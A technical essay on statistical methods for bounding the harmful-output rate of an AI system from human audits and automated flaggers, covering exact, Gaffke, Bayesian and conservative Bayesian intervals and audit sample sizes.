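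The numbers in these simulations come from a disputed survey. In April 2020 researchers tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara county, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty tests, or 1.5%, were positive. In the calibration data for the first version of the study, 3 of 371 negative samples had wrongly tested positive. Critics objected that all 50 positives could have been false. This is possible because 3 errors in 371 are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.1%, which is higher than the 1.5% of volunteers who tested positive.

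Cai and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the survey, reanalysed it. Before any adjustment for who had volunteered, the corrected estimate was 0.85%. The normal approximation gave an interval of 0.20% to 3.50%, which excludes zero, while test inversion gave 0 to 2.06%. The survey team had meanwhile collected results for another 2,953 negative samples, without testing any more residents. With those samples included, the exact interval became 0.68% to 1.87%, which excludes zero.

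For that second interval, Cai and colleagues pooled negative samples from different sources for illustration, as if the test had the same specificity on all of them. The guarantee also doesn't cover the estimates weighted by the county's demographics. They had to approximate the intervals for those estimates, and with the original calibration data the interval ran from 0.29% to 5.17%.

Bayer and colleagues use a faster method called melding. For each of the three counts (flags, false flags and failures caught), the exact interval's lower limits at every confidence level form one probability distribution, and its upper limits form another. To find the upper limit for the failure rate, the method repeatedly draws a flag rate from its upper distribution, and a false-flag rate and a sensitivity from their lower ones. It puts each set into the Rogan–Gladen formula and takes the 97.5% quantile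 of the results. For the lower limit, it draws each rate from the opposite distribution. This gives a narrower interval than using the worst limit for all three rates at once, because three extreme errors that all push the result in the same direction are unlikely.

Bayer and colleagues write in their abstract that the melded intervals appear to guarantee coverage in simulations, while competing methods fall far short. This finding is empirical, and they did not include the exact method of Cai and colleagues in the comparison. Bayer and colleagues also cite earlier simulations of weighted surveys in which the standard normal interval had coverage below 85% at prevalences below 2%, even with a perfect test.

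Neither method removes the need for a large calibration set. Cai and colleagues point out that the interval does not shrink to zero however many people take the test, because uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity remains. For an AI operator who already flags a million conversations, flagging more would barely narrow the interval. Cai and colleagues suggest retesting everyone who tests positive with an independent second test, which would eliminate almost all false positives. Checking the flagged conversations does the same for an AI flagger.

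If the operator also trusts a sensitivity estimate from elsewhere, the upper bound is much lower. Suppose the flagger caught 80 of 100 known failures. Its sensitivity is then at least 70.8%, with a 2.5% chance of error. The audit gives an upper bound of 737 failures in the flagged pool, also with a 2.5% chance of error. Dividing 737 by 0.708 gives about 1,040 failures in total, or a rate of 0.10%. This is an eighth of the two-pool bound and requires no checks of the unflagged pool.

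But the sensitivity figure has to hold for current traffic. If the flagger caught only 40% of current failures, the 600 flagged failures would imply 1,500 in total, and the true rate of 0.15% would be well above the bound. Checking 400 unflagged cases would probably not reveal the mistake, because even with 900 missed failures in the pool, all 400 would be clean 70% of the time. The two-pool bound of 0.85% is high because it covers this case and much worse ones.

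### Replacing the normal approximation in PPI

Prediction-powered inference requires an interval for the average of scores that are +1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false flag and 0 otherwise. If flagged and unflagged conversations are audited separately, an exact interval is easy to compute because the scores in each pool take only two values, so Clopper–Pearson applies. In a random audit of all conversations, the scores can take all three values, so the interval requires a method for the mean of a bounded variable.

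The simplest such methods produce valid but very wide intervals. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) gives the formulas. For scores between −1 and +1, Hoeffding's inequality adds 2 × √(ln 20 / (2n)) to the average to get a 95% upper bound. With 600 checks, this adds 10 percentage points. A later bound by Maurer and Pontil also uses the sample variance, and adds 2.9 points when people find no flagger errors. Both margins are too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 0.075%.

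Betting methods do much better. They test a candidate failure rate p with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each checked output is harmless, at odds that would be fair if the true rate were p. At fair odds, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the auditor can rule out p if that happens. After 600 clean checks, a gambler who stakes everything each time has 1/(1 − p)^600 dollars. This equals $20 at p = 0.498%, which is the exact upper bound for zero observed failures.

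Staking everything is generally a bad plan, because the first failure leaves the gambler with nothing. Practical betting methods stake less, which makes their intervals wider, but they let the auditor watch the results as they come in and stop early.

For an audit of fixed size, a bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 is now the better choice. To calculate the upper limit, the method adds one invented observation with the highest possible score to the sample. It then gives all the observations random weights that sum to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely. The upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of the resulting weighted average. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile when the invented observation has the lowest possible score instead. For yes-or-no data, the result is exactly the Clopper–Pearson interval.

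For two decades nobody could prove that the method works for other data. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) rediscovered it in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* and proved that it works for yes-or-no data and a slight generalisation. They thought a bound was most likely to fail on such data, because a sample of all zeros is common even when the mean is fairly high. Vlassis and Thomas proved the full conjecture in 2026, according to *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026).

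In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) compared the interval with other intervals on data that take the values 0, ½ and 1, which are PPI's three scores on a different scale. Abraham calculated coverage for 3,321 distributions by going through every possible sample. These are the results for samples of 30 and a nominal coverage of 95%.

| Interval | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
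| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.268 |
| Betting | 94.6% | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 99.1% | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.470 |
| Maurer–Pontil | 100% | 0.847 |
| Wald | 31.4% | 0.237 |

The betting method is valid in theory, and Abraham attributes its coverage of 94.6% to approximations in the calculation. Gaffke's interval is 17% narrower than the betting interval and only 13% wider than the Wald interval, whose coverage can drop below a third.

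Gaffke's method avoids the collapse of the PPI interval in the shared example. The table shows three of the most likely results of 600 random checks, with two-sided 95% intervals for the failure rate. Negative lower limits from Gaffke's method are set to zero.

| Flagger errors found | Chance | Normal approximation | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.191% to 0.209% | 0 to 0.81% |
| One false flag | 33% | −0.29% to 0.36% | 0 to 0.70% |
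| One missed failure | 4% | 0.04% to 0.69% | 0 to 1.13% |

All three exact intervals contain the true rate of 0.075%, but they are wider than the exact interval of 0 to 0.61% from a plain audit that ignores the flags and finds no failures. PPI starts from the flag rate of 0.2%, and 600 checks are too few to estimate how much of that comes from false flags. So at this failure rate, an exact version of PPI avoids false precision, but the operator has no reason to use it.

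When failures are common, Gaffke's exact interval is only slightly wider than the normal approximation. In the earlier case, where 10% of outputs are failures and people find 11 false flags and 6 missed failures in 600 checks, the normal approximation gives about 8.6% to 11.3% and Gaffke's method gives about 8.3% to 11.5%. The exact interval from the human verdicts alone, with 60 failures, would be 7.7% to 12.7%. Ming and colleagues prove that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the normal one in large samples. They also show that the underlying test is not quite the best possible, but their improvements do not yet produce a narrower interval that is generally useful.

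Gaffke's method does not suit a split audit that combines the scores from both pools into one sample. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) points out that when observations have different expected values, the guarantee covers the largest of those values, not their average. Checked conversations from the flagged and unflagged pools have very different expected scores. The operator should therefore bound each pool separately and add the results, as in the two-pool method.

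### Failures of different severity

Some audits grade each failure, for example from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst possible harm, and estimate the average severity. Accounting errors vary in size too, and the bound that Stringer helped devise for them, now called the Stringer bound, handles partial errors by adjusting the exact bound. Let U(k) be the exact upper bound after k failures, and list the severities t₁, t₂ and so on from the largest down:

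Stringer bound = U(0) + t₁ × [U(1) − U(0)] + t₂ × [U(2) − U(1)] + …

If every failure has severity 1, the terms of the Stringer bound cancel and it equals the ordinary exact bound. Suppose people check 600 random outputs and find one failure of severity 0.5. The exact 95% upper bounds for zero and one failure are 0.50% and 0.79%. Because the severity is 0.5, the Stringer bound is halfway between them, at 0.64%.

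The bound performs well in practice, but when Phan and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2021, no one had proved that it always achieves its stated coverage. It was known that the bound can fail when the permitted error is above 50%, which no auditor would choose. For smaller permitted errors, including the usual 5%, the question was still open.

Gaffke's method covers the same kind of data, and a 2026 proof establishes that it is valid. In the example with one half-severe failure, it gives 0.61%, slightly below Stringer's 0.64%. Stringer's closely related formula adds up separate bounds, while Gaffke's takes a single bound on the weighted total. If Stringer's result is never lower than Gaffke's at 5% permitted error, the proof would also establish that Stringer's method is valid at that level.

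All these methods require a known maximum severity. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that if values can be arbitrarily large, a test of the mean with a 5% limit on false positives never has more than a 5% chance of detecting a real difference. One output in a million could be harmful enough to dominate the average, and a sample of 600 would almost certainly miss it. An operator can use 600 checks to bound the average of a severity score capped at 1, but not the average financial loss per conversation, unless that loss is also capped.

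## Bayesian intervals and what the prior contributes

Operators usually want to know the probability that their system's failure rate is below some limit, which an exact bound doesn't tell them. Bayes' theorem gives that probability, but it requires a prior, which states how plausible each failure rate was before the audit. Most vague priors lead to nearly the same answer when an audit finds dozens of failures, but the choice of prior can change the upper limit sevenfold when the audit finds none.

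### Updating a beta prior

The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). If people check n random outputs and find k failures, the distribution after the audit, called the posterior, is

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes (2015) recommend this update with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), for engineers who have no failures on record. They wrote after someone on a Canadian broadcast called the safety of a series of gas-pipeline joints "absolute" because none had ever failed.

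After 600 clean checks, a uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 601) posterior for the failure rate. Its 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/601), or 0.497%, which is about 3/n, in agreement with the rule of three. The exact bound is almost the same, at 0.498%, because it is the 95% quantile of Beta(1, 600), the posterior after one fewer clean check.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. With this prior, the upper limit after a clean audit is about 1.92/n, or 0.32%.

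Neither prior reflects a belief that serious failures are rare. A Beta(1, 999) prior does, with a mean of 0.1%. It is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and then seeing 998 clean checks. A log-uniform prior also favours low rates, because it gives every tenfold range the same probability, so a rate between 0.01% and 0.1% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. The analyst has to choose the lowest rate it allows.

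| Prior | 95% limit before the audit | After 600 clean checks | After 1 failure in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 0.50% | 0.79% |
| Jeffreys | 99.4% | 0.32% | 0.65% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0.30% |
| Log-uniform from one in a million | 50% | 0.12% | 0.50% |
| Log-uniform from one in a billion | 35% | 0.07% | 0.50% |

The last limit after a clean audit, 0.068% before rounding, is below the example's true rate of 0.075%. It is lower than the one above it only because the analyst allowed for rates between one in a billion and one in a million, which are too low to distinguish with 600 checks. A single failure effectively rules out rates that low, and both log-uniform limits become 0.50%.

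Beta(1, 999) has the opposite weakness, because it counts for more than the audit even when the audit plainly contradicts it. If people found 60 failures in 600 checks, the uniform and Jeffreys limits would both be about 12.2%, but this prior would give 4.6%, less than half the observed rate of 10%.

### Coverage of the Bayesian limits

Suppose the true failure rate is just above 0.32%, the Jeffreys limit when an audit of 600 finds no failures. At that rate, an audit of that size finds none about 15% of the time (e^−1.92), and the limit is then too low. If it finds any, the limit is at least 0.65%, which is above the true rate. The nominal 95% limit therefore has about 85% coverage at that rate. The same calculation, at a rate just above each prior's own limit, gives 68% for Beta(1, 999), 53% and 34% for the two log-uniform priors, and almost exactly 95% for the uniform prior.

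A Bayesian can accept the 85% because the Jeffreys limit is always correct for true rates below 0.32%, and 95% of the limits are correct overall if failure rates vary across systems as the prior describes. Breitung and Maes make this argument for the uniform prior, whose intervals always have the stated coverage when averaged over all true rates from 0 to 100%.

That average is less useful to a regulator, because most of it comes from failure rates that no developer would submit for approval. The regulator also doesn't choose which systems are submitted, and a developer whose system fails slightly too often has an incentive to submit it anyway. If the regulator required a Jeffreys limit of 0.32% or less, such a system would pass about one audit in seven. The uniform prior therefore suits certification, where its limit is nearly the same as the exact bound. The other priors need a separate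 argument that they describe the systems under review.

The uniform prior is a poor basis for an estimate, though. After an audit that finds no failures, its posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), or 0.17% for 600 checks, which is more than twice the true rate. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object that the uniform prior pulls estimates of rare events towards its mean of one half. They propose an estimate of about 1/(2.5n) instead, which gives 0.067% here.

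### A joint model of flags and audit

The flags add two more unknowns, the flagger's sensitivity and its specificity. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, put priors on these and on the rate, then fit all three together. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, their model can't produce a negative rate, because the prior on the rate excludes negative values.

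A Bayesian analysis of the Santa Clara antibody survey, in which 1.5% of tests were positive, gave a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection rate when it used uniform priors and one set of calibration data. A second version let the test's accuracy vary between studies, using 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity. With a weak prior on that variation, the upper limit rose to 16%. Three studies can't rule out a very low sensitivity in the survey, and if the test caught only a tenth of infections, a 15% infection rate would produce 1.5% positive tests. A stronger prior, under which sensitivity differs by only a few percentage points between studies, lowered the limit to 2.1%. The median estimate was 1.6% under both priors.

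For the shared example, let p be the failure rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. As in the Rogan–Gladen correction, the flag rate f is s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p), and the precision is s × p / f. The model also uses the failure rate in the unflagged pool, which is (1 − s) × p / (1 − f).

Each quantity has its own binomial data: 2,000 flags in a million conversations, 60 failures in 200 checks of flagged conversations, and no failures in 400 checks of unflagged ones. The posterior is proportional to the product of the three binomial probabilities and the priors. The table shows the effect of changing one prior at a time.

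| Prior on the failure rate | Prior on sensitivity | Prior on specificity | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | Uniform | 0.48% |
| Uniform | Uniform | Fixed at 99.86% | 0.48% |
| Beta(1, 999) | Uniform | Uniform | 0.21% |
| Uniform | Uniform from 50% to 100% | Uniform | 0.12% |
| Uniform | Beta(81, 21) | Uniform | 0.09% |

If the flagger catches 80 of 100 known failures in a test, a uniform prior on its sensitivity becomes Beta(81, 21). Using this distribution in the model lowers the upper limit on the failure rate by a factor of five. Replacing the uniform prior on the failure rate with Beta(1, 999) then makes almost no difference. The flagger's specificity hardly matters, because people have checked 200 flagged conversations and so measured the false flags directly.

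Even the uniform prior on sensitivity is a strong assumption. It gives an upper limit of 0.48% for this audit, while the exact two-pool bound, which assumes no prior on sensitivity, is 0.85%. For the rate to be that high, the flagger would have to catch only about 7% of failures, and a uniform prior gives sensitivities that low only a 7% chance. If the flagger had missed 5,000 failures, the true rate would be 0.56%, above the Bayesian limit, yet the 400 checks of unflagged items would still find no failures 13% of the time.

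Sensitivity causes the same problem in records of AI incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) ranks types of security risk by how often they occur, after a Bayesian correction for classifier error. Some of the 90% intervals for these ranks run from 6th to 20th, and the paper attributes their width to low precision, few observations or unmeasured sensitivity.

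### What clean trials can support

Software engineers had this argument decades ago about aircraft, whose critical systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures can support. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it survives another t hours is

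t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a clean run supports only even odds of another clean run of the same length. To have even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, one would first have to observe the program for a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

With a uniform prior, the probability that the next m outputs are all harmless after n clean checks is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 600 clean checks, that is 50% for the next 600 outputs and 0.06% for the next million. The Jeffreys prior gives 71% for the next 600, so even the shorter prediction depends on which vague prior one picks.

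When a claim is stronger than the test alone can support, the extra confidence has to come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and that has run for a thousand hours in testing without failure. Under one prior that just meets the requirement with this test result, the program's chance of surviving a million hours was already 46% before the test, and the test raised it to 50%.

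Kaur calls the same limit in AI evaluations an "evidential ceiling", meaning the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses. If 600 checks find no failures, the odds that the system never fails, rather than failing 0.5% of the time, increase by a factor of 20. If the alternative is a failure rate of 0.075%, the odds increase by a factor of only 1.6.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the argument but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether the automatic judge of those tests could be trusted. An operator has the same problem with an automated flagger.

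### Worst-case priors

Few people can defend a complete prior, but many can defend one or two statements about it. Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for those statements and then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to claim that it is below 0.5%. After a clean audit, the calculation goes as follows:

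1. Put the whole 80% at exactly 0.1%, the highest rate the statement allows. This makes a clean audit as unlikely as possible for a good system.
2. Put the other 20% at 0.5%, the lowest rate that breaks the claim. This makes a clean audit as likely as possible for a bad system.
3. Apply Bayes' theorem to these two points.

With prior confidence θ in a rate of at most ε, the confidence that the rate is below the limit L is then at least

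θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

For 600 clean checks, this is 97.8%. The number of clean checks needed to reach 95% depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.1% | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,282 |
| 50% | 734 |
| 80% | 389 |
| 90% | 187 |

The exact method needs 598 checks, so a conservative Bayesian may need more or fewer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The conservative Bayesian calculation requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident. No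 amount of driving supports a claim stricter than the hundredfold goal, because the prior doesn't specify how probability is spread over rates below it.

After a single failure, the least favourable prior instead puts the 80% at the lowest possible rate, where a failure would be least likely. If that rate is one in a million, one failure in 600 checks reduces the assessor's guaranteed confidence from 97.8% to 1.6%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, defend such results as a sign that the stated beliefs were not detailed enough. An assessor who expects some failures has to say in advance how unlikely a near-zero failure rate is.

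They also measured how much a full prior adds beyond a few probabilities taken from it. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs give 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of the failure rate and assumed the worst case within each range. Reaching the same confidence then took between 39,000 and 47,000 clean runs, depending on where they drew the ranges. Most of the apparent strength of the 4,602 runs therefore came from the shape of the prior within those ranges, which nobody had justified.

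A prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for an upper limit is not the worst for the expected failure rate, and that using it to estimate that rate produces optimistic errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also found that even a cautious reading of a log can be dangerously optimistic when the log doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies sets of priors to language models and reports the highest and lowest posterior curves that the set allows.

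### Evidence from earlier models

Operators usually have some earlier evidence to include in the prior, such as audits of a previous model. Suppose people found no failures in 3,000 random checks of the previous model and none in 600 checks of the new one. With a uniform starting prior, the 95% upper limit on the new model's failure rate is 0.083% if each old check counts as much as a new one, 0.33% if it counts a tenth as much, and 0.50% if the old checks are ignored.

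Throwing away the 3,000 checks wastes information, because models from one developer often share training data, safety methods and users. An analyst who ignores these similarities is also making an assumption. Gelman and Carpenter make a similar point about non-Bayesian analyses. The Santa Clara team had treated the test's accuracy as identical everywhere, which is a very strong, unstated prior.

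But the new model may have a different failure rate. If its true rate were 0.3%, the 600 new checks would find no failures 16% of the time, and full reuse would then give a limit less than a third of the true rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. They add that a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If five earlier models all met a requirement and one starts with a uniform prior on the chance that a model meets it, the chance that the sixth does is only 6/7, or 86%, and even that assumes the sixth model is like the others.

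Giving earlier evidence reduced weight is more defensible, though the reduction can be large. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car moving from winter to summer traffic, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's worst-case analysis, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provided about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Only the car's surroundings changed in that example, whereas a new AI model changes the system itself.

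Zhao and colleagues considered how much testing a new version needs after the old one has driven 69 million clean miles. If it is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. With 99% confidence it needs 19 million miles of its own, and with 80% confidence it needs 170 million. A small doubt about the new version can therefore add more testing than the old evidence removes. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a Bayesian method for evaluating language models, permits the reuse of earlier evidence "when justified", but leaves the user with the hard task of deciding when that is.

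Priors based on expert judgement also face a practical objection. Quigley and Revie note that experts find it hard to state probabilities precisely enough for rare events, and that they must do so before seeing the data. An operator who writes down a prior after a clean audit has probably used the audit twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood.

### What a sensitivity table should contain

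An operator who reports a Bayesian limit should publish a table of how it changes with the prior. It should contain:

- the exact bound from the same audit, as a reference;
- a row each for the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior and any informative prior, with the source of the informative one and the date on which the operator fixed it;
- a row that discounts the evidence behind the informative prior, for example by counting each old check as a tenth;
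- for every row, the 95% limit before the audit, after it, and after one more failure than people found;
- for every row, the chance of an equally good audit if the true rate were just above the limit;
- separate rows for different priors on the flagger's sensitivity, if the model uses flags.

The limit before the audit is easy to leave out of the table, but it is often the most informative column. Under Beta(1, 999) it is 0.30%, so that prior alone supports a claim that the rate is below 0.3%, without any audit data. In the example's joint model, the claim that fewer than 0.1% of conversations are harmful holds only in the row that relies on the test with 100 known failures. A reader checking that claim can start with where those 100 failures came from.

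## How many outputs must be verified

An operator with no prior must rely entirely on the checks for evidence that the failure rate is low. The minimum number of checks depends only on the failure-rate limit being certified and the acceptable risk of certifying a system that exceeds it. A good system often fails an audit of the minimum size, so the operator should also specify how many failures the audit allows and how likely a good system is to pass.

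### The minimum for each limit

Solving the exact zero-event bound for n gives the number of clean checks that certify a limit L at 95% confidence:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L)

For 95% confidence with no failures allowed, the number of outputs to verify is about 3.00/L. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula and the constant rises to 4.61. At 95% confidence, the constant is 4.74 if one failure is allowed and 6.30 if two are.

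| Limit | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One allowed, 95% | Two allowed, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| One in a million | 3.00 million | 4.61 million | 4.74 million | 6.30 million |

Moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires about 54% more checks, and a failure-rate limit ten times lower requires ten times as many. A public benchmark with a few hundred prompts can therefore establish a limit of about 1% at best.

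Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per conversation and works 1,800 hours a year. The 1% limit then takes 10 hours of reading, and the 0.01% limit takes 1,000. The last row takes about 100,000 hours at 95% confidence with no failures, or 55 years for one reviewer. Allowing one failure at the same confidence raises this to 158,000 hours, and allowing two raises it to 210,000. At 99% confidence with no failures, it takes 154,000 hours. Even if each output took only 20 seconds to judge, the 95% case with no failures would take one reviewer more than nine years.

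Certifying several systems together requires more checks per system, because the certificates must share the 5% risk. For ten candidate filters and a limit of 1%, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that each filter needs 528 clean checks instead of 299.

They also show how to avoid dividing the 5% among the tests when the candidates are nested, as when an operator is choosing among ten thresholds for one flagger. The operator fixes the limit on missed failures in advance and first tests the threshold that flags the most outputs. If it passes the audit, the operator tests the next one, which flags fewer, and continues until one fails. The operator then uses the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the full 5% because a false certificate is possible only if the first threshold that misses too many failures passes its own test.

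### Planning to pass

If a system's true failure rate is a fraction f of the limit, a zero-event audit of the minimum size finds no failures with a probability of about 0.05^f. A system at half the limit passes about 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit about 74%. A system has an 80% chance of passing if its true rate is about one thirteenth of the limit.

Allowing a few failures, and checking more outputs to compensate, improves these odds. All the plans below certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.

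| Failures allowed | Checks | Passes at half the limit | At a fifth | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To choose the number of checks n and the number of allowed failures c together, the operator needs a realistic guess at the true rate as well as the limit. The search goes like this:

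1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the smallest n at which a system failing at exactly the limit has at most a 5% chance of c or fewer failures.
3. Calculate the chance that a system with the guessed rate has c or fewer failures in n checks.
4. If that chance is below the target, say 80%, add one to c and go back to step 2.

When the true rate is 0.075%, as in the example, and the limit is 0.5%, the search stops at one allowed failure and 947 checks, which gives an 84% chance of passing. A limit of 0.15%, twice the true rate, takes about 13,000 checks with 12 failures allowed. A limit of 0.1% takes about 88,000 checks with 72 allowed. The number of checks rises steeply as the limit approaches the true rate because the audit has to distinguish between the two.

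An operator limited to 600 checks can choose how many failures to tolerate. If the audit tolerates none, passing certifies a limit of 0.50%, and the example's system passes 64% of the time. Tolerating one failure raises the limit to 0.79% and the system's chance of passing to 92%. I expect many operators to prefer the weaker limit if a failed audit delays a release.

The operator has to fix the plan before the audit starts. Suppose people do 2,995 checks, find one failure, and then extend the audit to 4,742 checks, the sample size at which the plan allows one failure. A system failing at exactly 0.1% would pass this combined procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that if labels from a failed audit help to redesign a filter, they cannot then certify the new version. The next attempt therefore needs a fresh sample, and the budget should allow for one.

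### Why adaptive selection does not help

Choosing outputs more cleverly cannot reduce these numbers by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider audits in which people may choose each output in light of all earlier verdicts, may stop at any point under a rule fixed in advance, and may label every flagged output as well. The aim is to certify that N₀ unflagged outputs contain fewer than m failures. Let δ be the permitted risk of a false certificate, and β the chance of getting no certificate when the pool contains no failures. In a pool with no failures, the expected number of unflagged outputs that people must check is at least

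(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

The proof starts with a clean pool and hides m failures in it at random. If people would have checked T outputs in the clean pool, the chance that any of the hidden failures is among them is at most m × T/N₀. If none is, people see the same verdicts as in the clean pool, so they make the same choices, stop at the same point and issue the same certificate, which is now false. People certify a clean pool with probability at least 1 − β, so they issue a false certificate with probability at least 1 − β − m × T/N₀. Requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

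Adaptive selection fails because a run of harmless verdicts doesn't indicate where a failure might be. Labels on flagged outputs are the same in both pools, so they don't help either. An operator can avoid this result only by assuming something about where the failures are.

In the example, N₀ is 998,000. The table sets β and δ to 5% and compares the theorem's minimum with an ordinary random audit that finds no failures.

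| To certify fewer than | Minimum for any method | Clean random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 missed failures | 90 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 898 | 2,986 |
| 100 | 8,982 | 29,455 |
| 10 | 89,820 | 258,348 |
| 1 | 898,200 | 948,100 |

In most rows, the random audit needs about three times the calculated minimum, almost entirely because the proof sets that minimum too low. The term m × T/N₀ overstates the chance of finding a hidden failure because it counts a sample with two such failures twice. Using the exact chance raises the minimum for 1,000 missed failures from 898 to about 2,800, so ordinary random sampling is within about 7% of the best possible method.

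These figures are for a pool with no missed failures. The example's pool has 150, and 2,986 random checks have only a 64% chance of finding none of them. To rule out even one missed failure, as in the last row, people would have to read 95% of the pool.

### Rates that no audit can reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli shared Littlewood and Strigini's doubt that tests could establish the low failure rates aircraft software requires. They also rejected two proposed ways around the problem. They found that reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, would need too much testing as well. The other proposal was to run several separately written versions of a program, assuming they would fail independently. They objected that no feasible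 experiment could confirm independence at such low rates.

An operator who runs two flaggers faces the same objection. Suppose each catches 80% of the 750 failures. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 30 of the failures, but if they make the same mistakes, both miss 150. To find out which is true, people would have to check outputs that neither flagger marked. Even if those nearly one million outputs included 150 failures, people would have to check more than 6,000 on average to find one.

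Directly checking enough outputs to support a limit of one in a million is infeasible, and most teams can't check enough for a limit of 0.01% either. The rest of the support has to come from a prior or from an assumption about the flagger.

### What a trusted minimum sensitivity buys

If the operator assumes that the flagger catches at least half of all failures, then with the 2,000 flags in the example there can be at most 4,000 failures, or 0.40% of conversations. This bound requires no checks, and it is lower than the 0.50% bound from 600 random checks that find no failures.

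Checking flagged outputs lowers the limit further, as in the earlier calculation with a measured sensitivity. If 60 of 200 flagged outputs prove harmful, the limit falls to about 0.14%. An audit that found no harmful outputs would need about 2,100 checks to reach the same limit.

If a flagger catches at least half of all failures and marks 40 outputs out of 100 million, there can be at most 80 failures, or 0.8 per million. But if it catches only 5% of failures, the 40 flags could correspond to 800 failures, and checking all 40 would not reveal that the assumption was wrong.

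The zero-event formula also gives the number of known failures needed to show that a flagger meets a minimum sensitivity. If the flagger catches five out of five, the operator can claim a sensitivity of at least 50% with 95% confidence, because a flagger with lower sensitivity would catch all five at most 3.1% of the time. At the same confidence, claiming at least 90% requires catching 29 out of 29, and claiming at least 95% requires catching 59 out of 59.

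Those known failures must be a random sample of the failures in current traffic. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that failures found by reviewing only selected items don't meet this condition. At the example's failure rate, finding five failures takes about 6,700 random checks on average, and finding 59 takes about 79,000. The assumption saves work only if the operator already has such a sample or accepts the minimum without checking it.

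### Limits on the judge's error rates

Constrained maximum likelihood uses assumptions about both kinds of flagger error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the failure rate p, the sensitivity s and the false-flag rate f together, from a small set of human labels and a large set of verdicts from an AI judge. With q for the flag rate, s × p + f × (1 − p), the log-likelihood is

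a ln(ps) + b ln(p(1 − s)) + c ln((1 − p)f) + d ln((1 − p)(1 − f)) + F ln(q) + G ln(1 − q)

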